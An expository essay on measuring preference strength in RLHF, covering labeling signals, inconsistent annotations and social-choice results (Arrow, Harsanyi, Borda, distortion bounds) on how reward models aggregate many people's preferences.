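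I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers, though. Both models were barely better than chance on unweighted pairs, and the results depended heavily on the KL penalty. With the penalty weight cut to a tenth, the payment-trained model scored 65% and the vote-trained model 50%. With the weight raised to two and a half times the original, both scored 34%. The payment-trained model did better on the payment-weighted measure at all three penalty weights, but the researchers reported no significance tests for these comparisons.

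The payments were also hypothetical. The researchers cite evidence that stated and real payments usually don't differ greatly, but it doesn't come from people judging chatbot answers. On a small shared set, the labelers agreed only about 67% of the time. The researchers also rescaled each labeler's payments to have the same spread before pooling them, which requires a further assumption about how to compare people.

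### Cheaper signals of strength

Developers could avoid asking for payments if ordinary labeling already recorded some sign of preference strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) tries using response times, on the theory that people choose faster when one answer is much better. If an annotator took 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds over three comparisons, the method trains the reward model to give the first pair the largest score gap and the third the smallest. It ranks each annotator's comparisons separately, so differences in speed between annotators don't matter.

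The method uses only the order of the response times, but that can be enough to learn cardinal utilities. Under reasonable assumptions, a complete ranking of the gaps between options determines utility up to au + b. Economists debated this kind of comparison between transitions in the 1930s.

In simulations with artificial response times, the method needed only 61–83% as much data as Bradley–Terry to match its performance. Response times worked poorly on MultiPref, a dataset of real comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. The paper suggests this may be because annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which obscured how long the choice itself took.

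Four people judged each pair. Treating more agreement among them as a stronger preference improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. Annotators' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414).

However, agreement is itself a kind of choice frequency. Four people would probably all reject the spelling mistake and all reject the dangerous dose, so we can't use agreement to judge which error matters more. Measuring agreement also requires several people to label each pair.

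One annotator is enough to provide graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Developers have often assigned numbers to these grades by hand. Meta's Llama 2 team, for example, tried requiring the better answer's score to lead by an extra 3, 2, 1 or 0 points, depending on the grade. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the boundaries between grades from the data. Its model assumes that an annotator perceives the gap between the two answers' scores with logistic noise and reports the grade whose range contains the perceived gap.

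Suppose "slightly better" covers perceived gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, "better" covers 1.5 to 3, and "significantly better" covers anything above 3. An answer that is really 2 points ahead would get those grades about 20%, 35% and 27% of the time. In the remaining 18% of cases, annotators would call the answers about equal or prefer the other one. Training adjusts the scores and the boundaries together to make the observed grades as likely as possible.

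The researchers compared this with three hand-set methods, using two datasets, three base models and two benchmarks. The version that treats the two answers symmetrically had the best average score in 7 of the 12 combinations. On a held-out test of 448 examples, it predicted the correct one of seven grades 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The other reward models, with boundaries fitted after training, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%.

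These grades clearly contain information about strength that a reward model can learn. But the benchmarks mostly test whether the model ranks answers correctly, so they don't show whether it would make better trade-offs between prompts. The model also learns one set of boundaries between grades for everyone, although one annotator's "slightly better" might be another's "better".

### Labels without a stable preference

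All of these methods assume that people have a preference strength to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often don't have one. In the PRISM dataset, one person saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" on three occasions and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

The researchers checked how common such inconsistencies were by finding nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated more than once. In PRISM, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases, or about 20%. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, they found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. People's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 15 points about 29% of the time. One annotator rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording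 and 0 in the other.

The researchers examined 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt and answer were identical. They classified 25 of these (57%) as "non-attitudes", where the person seemed to have no real preference but answered anyway. Because the sample included only inconsistent cases, the 57% is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

Numerical ratings might be less stable than choices. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people sometimes choose A over B but rate B higher. If ratings are less stable, asking for payments or ratings could add noise along with information about strength of preference. Pure indifference would cause little trouble for Bradley–Terry with enough repeated votes, because random choices split evenly and produce a score gap of zero.

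But some of the inconsistency is systematic. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It isn't known whether removing them would produce better reward models. In most preference datasets, the same person rarely judges the same answer twice, so developers usually can't check how stable their labels are.

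## Combining the preferences of many people

Arrow's theorem shows that no satisfactory method can combine people's preferences using rankings alone. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that also measuring the strength of each person's preferences isn't enough to solve this problem. A group also needs some way to compare one person's utility with another's.

### Sen's result and Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose each person has a cardinal utility function with its own arbitrary unit and zero. Independence now requires the group's ranking of A against B to depend only on people's utilities for A and B. Ann's utility is 3 for A and 2 for B. If we multiply her utilities by 100 and subtract 200, they become 100 and 0, and other choices of unit and zero would give any other pair in which A is higher. So the group can learn from these two utilities only that she prefers A to B. The gap between them is meaningful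 when compared with her gap between B and C, but independence rules out using C. The group is left with rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

The utilities below fit the three rankings that produced a majority cycle.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cara | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum with Ben's numbers multiplied by 10 | 5 | 22 | 13 |

If the three people's utilities are measured in the same unit, adding them breaks the cycle and A wins. Otherwise, Ben's utilities could just as well be 0, 20 and 10, and B would win.

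If we can compare people's levels of utility, a group can rank options by how well off the worst-off person would be. This rule meets Arrow's other conditions and needs only ordinal utilities, not cardinal ones.

John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities up. His 1955 theorem has three conditions:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
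2. The group's preferences satisfy them too.
3. If everybody is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c.

By the third condition, the group's utility for a gamble depends only on the individuals' utilities for it. Each person's utility for an even chance of X or Y is the average of their utilities for X and Y, and the same is true of the group. The rule that turns individual utilities into group utility must therefore preserve averages, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that.

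Harsanyi's theorem doesn't fix the weights. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 10 and divide his weight by 10, W stays the same, so his weight has no meaning until we choose a unit for his utilities. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cite the theorem as a reason to train reward models on average utility, and add the condition that the group treats people symmetrically. But symmetry justifies equal weights only if everyone's utilities are in the same unit. Aouad et al. also note that their utilities are for outcomes that are certain, whereas Harsanyi's are for gambles (and so reflect people's attitudes to risk).

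### How reward models pool votes

With unlimited votes and the ability to give each answer any score, a standard Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores rather than by the sum of people's utilities. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against alternatives drawn at random from the pool.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Let D(z) be the share of answer z in the pool, and P(y over z) the share of people who choose y over z. At the lowest loss, a small change in r(y) makes no difference, which requires

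Σ D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) · P(y over z),

where both sums run over all answers z. The right side is y's Borda score. The left side is the win rate that the scores predict for y against the pool. It rises with r(y), and it is the same function of r(y) for every answer, so the answer with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization follows Borda as well.

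Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 40% rank them B, C, A, and everybody votes accordingly. A beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. But if the three answers are equally common in the pool, B has a Borda score of 63% and A has 57%, counting identical answers as half a win. B scores higher because it beats C every time, and it outscores A whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the pool.

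Arrow's independence condition was meant to exclude this kind of dependence on C. This dependence matters in practice because language models often write the same answer in many slightly different ways. If C has many paraphrases, its share of the pool increases, which raises B's score relative to A's. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, though developers then have to decide how to measure similarity. Many developers instead replace the votes on each pair with the majority verdict before training. This ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which would put A first.

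A real reward model's scores can't be set independently of each other, because the same parameters determine all of them. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model whose scores are linear in the answers' features can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the lower-ranked one.

### A large loss and a single vote

Aouad and colleagues describe a case in which most votes favor an option that lowers average utility. Suppose an option gives 70% of people a gain of 1 over the status quo and the other 30% a loss, and everyone has a choice sharpness η of 1. The table shows what happens as the loss grows.

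| Loss to each of the 30% | Average utility | Share of choices for the option | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 54.8% | 0.19 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

With a loss of 10, the option is bad on average but still wins just over half the choices, so it gets a positive score. Someone who loses 2 already votes against the option 88% of the time, so a larger loss can't raise that rate much.

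Aouad and colleagues also derive a more general version of this bias. If the differences between answers' features follow a normal distribution, fitting Bradley–Terry gives a weighted average of people's utilities, in which each person's weight is the average variance of their votes. The variance is about 0.20 for someone whose votes on a pair split 73% to 27%, and about 0.01 for someone whose votes split 99% to 1%. Each unit of utility therefore gets less weight if it belongs to someone with strong preferences.

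The result also depends on who does the labeling. For models that choose between two answers, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that RLHF has the same effect on people's average welfare as picking a labeler at random for each question and following their vote. The proof assumes linear utilities and the same mix of questions in training and use. In the example with a loss of 10, if the losing group supplied 32% of the labels instead of 30%, the option's share of choices would fall to 49.7% and its score would turn negative, although nobody's utilities had changed.

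One advantage of ignoring the strength of preferences is that labelers can't gain influence by exaggerating. In the same setting, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if labelers never vote by mistake, none of them can do better by lying about their preferences. A method that relied on people's reports of how much they care would need some other protection against exaggeration.

### How much average utility a method can lose

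*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that no method can reliably find the answer with the highest average utility from one vote per person, even with unlimited voters. The paper assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same η. It measures a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

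Suppose η is 5 and there are many possible answers. For 20% of people, answer A is worth 1 and every other answer is worth 0. For the other 80%, A is worth 0 and every other answer is worth 0.1. A's average utility is 0.20, and every other answer's is 0.08. But A wins only 50.1% of its comparisons, and a tiny change in the sizes of the groups would make every comparison an exact tie. With an exact tie, a method that uses only these votes can't distinguish A from the other answers, and will almost always select one of the others.

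The logistic curve is steepest around zero, so many small gains produce more votes than a few large gains with the same total. By making the small gains even smaller, Gölz and colleagues show that every method has a distortion of at least

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many answers and one vote per person. This is 2.53 at η = 5, and close to η/2 for larger values. The bound grows with η because people who choose more reliably reveal less about how much they care.

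Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no rival beats on average, achieves exactly this bound. To see why, let L = 1/4 be the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η be its average slope between 0 and η. For any two policies x and y, x's win rate is at most

½ + η · (L · average utility of x − ℓ · average utility of y).

The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. So L times the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the highest average utility, and the distortion is at most L/ℓ, which is 2.53 at η = 5.

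RLHF does worse than Nash learning. Without a KL constraint, it picks the Borda winner, whose distortion is at least about η when η is large. That distortion is at most the square of Nash learning's, and this upper bound is 6.4 at η = 5.

RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in η when there is a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose η is 5, and people's utilities for three answers are as follows.

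| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose also that nearly all the comparisons involve C. A beats C 3.2% of the time and B beats C 3.6% of the time, so B gets a higher score than A. If the starting model almost never gives C, and the KL constraint prevents that from changing much, RLHF trains the model to give B rather than A, even though B gives people less than a sixth of the average utility they would get from A. About 71% of people would choose A over B, but the data contain hardly any comparisons of the two. In a similar example with η = 10, the ratio between the two average utilities is more than 600.

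This example needs comparison data that differ greatly from the starting model's answers. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. If the compared answers come from the starting model's distribution, RLHF with capped rewards has a distortion proportional to η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. That seems like a good reason for developers to collect votes on answers from the model they are about to train.

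Typical losses may also be much smaller than the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted utilities to each participant in four datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, then tested a method that in effect follows a randomly chosen participant. The method's worst-case distortion has no upper bound, but it lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare here. The worst case requires a pattern in which a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, which they did not find.

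### Using majorities to estimate the average

Aouad and colleagues propose fitting reward models with the sign estimator, which chooses scores whose order agrees with as many votes as possible, instead of minimizing the logistic loss. It finds the right order if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for everyone who likes an answer more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount.

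Under this assumption, two answers with the same average utility split the votes evenly. Raising one answer's average utility increases its share, so the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training can still get the order wrong, because it also fits the sizes of the majorities.

The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the survey answers of real people and had it estimate how often each would prefer one chatbot answer to another. They then fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average of these functions as the truth. Bradley–Terry disagreed with this average on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%. When the researchers made the simulated people differ much more, the rates were 18% and 11%. The simulated people's utilities did not satisfy the symmetry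 assumption, so the method seems to tolerate some asymmetry.

The sign estimator fails on the 70/30 example, though. The average is −2.3, with 70% of people 3.3 above it and 30% 7.7 below it, so the distribution is far from symmetric. The option wins 51.2% of the choices, so the sign estimator also ranks it higher. The method works when the majority agrees with the average, which isn't the case here.

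### More than one vote per person

Suppose half of one population wants longer answers and half wants shorter ones, while half of a second population wants formal answers and half wants casual ones. If these preferences are equally strong, every pair of answers splits the votes evenly in both populations, so we need more than one vote per person to tell the populations apart. Two votes per person are enough, because people in the first population will answer two questions about length consistently.

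Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, turn this into a general result. They assume that:

1. Each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features.
2. Each person's list of weights, treated as a vector, has length 1.
3. Developers can find pairs of answers that differ in any combination of features they choose.

These assumptions exclude the examples of Gölz and colleagues, so one comparison per person is enough to find the average utility of every answer. But one comparison per person isn't enough to find how unequally people benefit. Two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of preferences, and so does a single comparison that also records whether the preference is strong. A developer could then choose an answer with a slightly lower average if it left fewer people badly off.

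Asking people the same question twice gives less information. In the 70/30 example, about 28% of people would change their vote, compared with 50% if everyone had the same weak preference. The lower rate would show that the population is divided, but not whether the minority loses 10 or 100, because the minority would vote against the option both times in either case.

Developers also have to be willing to choose an answer that loses to every alternative by majority vote, because such an answer can have the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still holds with several votes per person for any method that avoids these answers. Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically don't record which votes came from the same person.

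### Choosing a common unit

All these results about average utility put different people's utilities in a common unit. Ge and colleagues do this with their second assumption, which gives everyone the same total strength of preference to divide among the features, so someone who cares intensely about everything gets the same total as someone who hardly cares about anything.

Rescaling each person's answers has a similar effect. *ELQA* (2022), a collection of questions and answers about English, expresses each rating as the number of standard deviations above or below that rater's average. *ReasonEdit* (2026), on evaluating edited images, converts each rater's scores to percentiles and then maps them onto a normal curve. *PEBS* (2026) estimates a separate unit and zero point for each rater, because pooling the raw ratings means fitting an average rater who may not resemble any actual person.

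These corrections make sense if raters differ only in how they use the scale. But suppose Ann would pay $1, $2 and $3 for three improvements, and Ben would pay $10, $20 and $30. Dividing by each person's spread, as in the willingness-to-pay experiment, makes their answers identical. Treating them as identical is right if Ben is just richer, but wrong if he cares ten times as much about the improvements.

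Rescaling can also break Arrow's independence condition. If we put Ann's utilities of 3, 2 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between A and B is 1/3. If we then add an answer D that she values at −7, the gap shrinks to 1/10. Adding D therefore reduces Ann's influence over the choice between A and B, even if nobody wants D.

Gölz and colleagues also keep utilities between 0 and 1, but they don't require each person to use the whole range. They get a common unit by using the same η for everyone, so that equal win rates count as equal gains in utility for everyone. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth proposed a similar unit, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive, which he took to be equally valuable for everyone. If "perceive" means picking the better option 75% of the time, this increment is 1.1/η for everyone when η is shared.

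The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defended Edgeworth's unit in 1975. Roughly, he assumed that a group should prefer a change if at least half its members prefer it and the rest notice no difference. If this holds no matter who benefits or how well off they already are, one person's barely noticeable gain must count as much as another's. The group should then maximize the total number of these increments.

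An ordinalist can reply that noticing a difference isn't the same as caring about it. An editor may pick the better answer more reliably than an ordinary reader who would gain just as much from it. Votes depend only on η times the utility gap, so we can't tell from them whether one person is more reliable than another or gains more.

The same problem affects the 70/30 example. If the minority has an η of 10 instead of 1, and loses 1 instead of 10, everyone votes exactly as before. But the average utility is now 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the option that seemed to be a mistake is the right choice.
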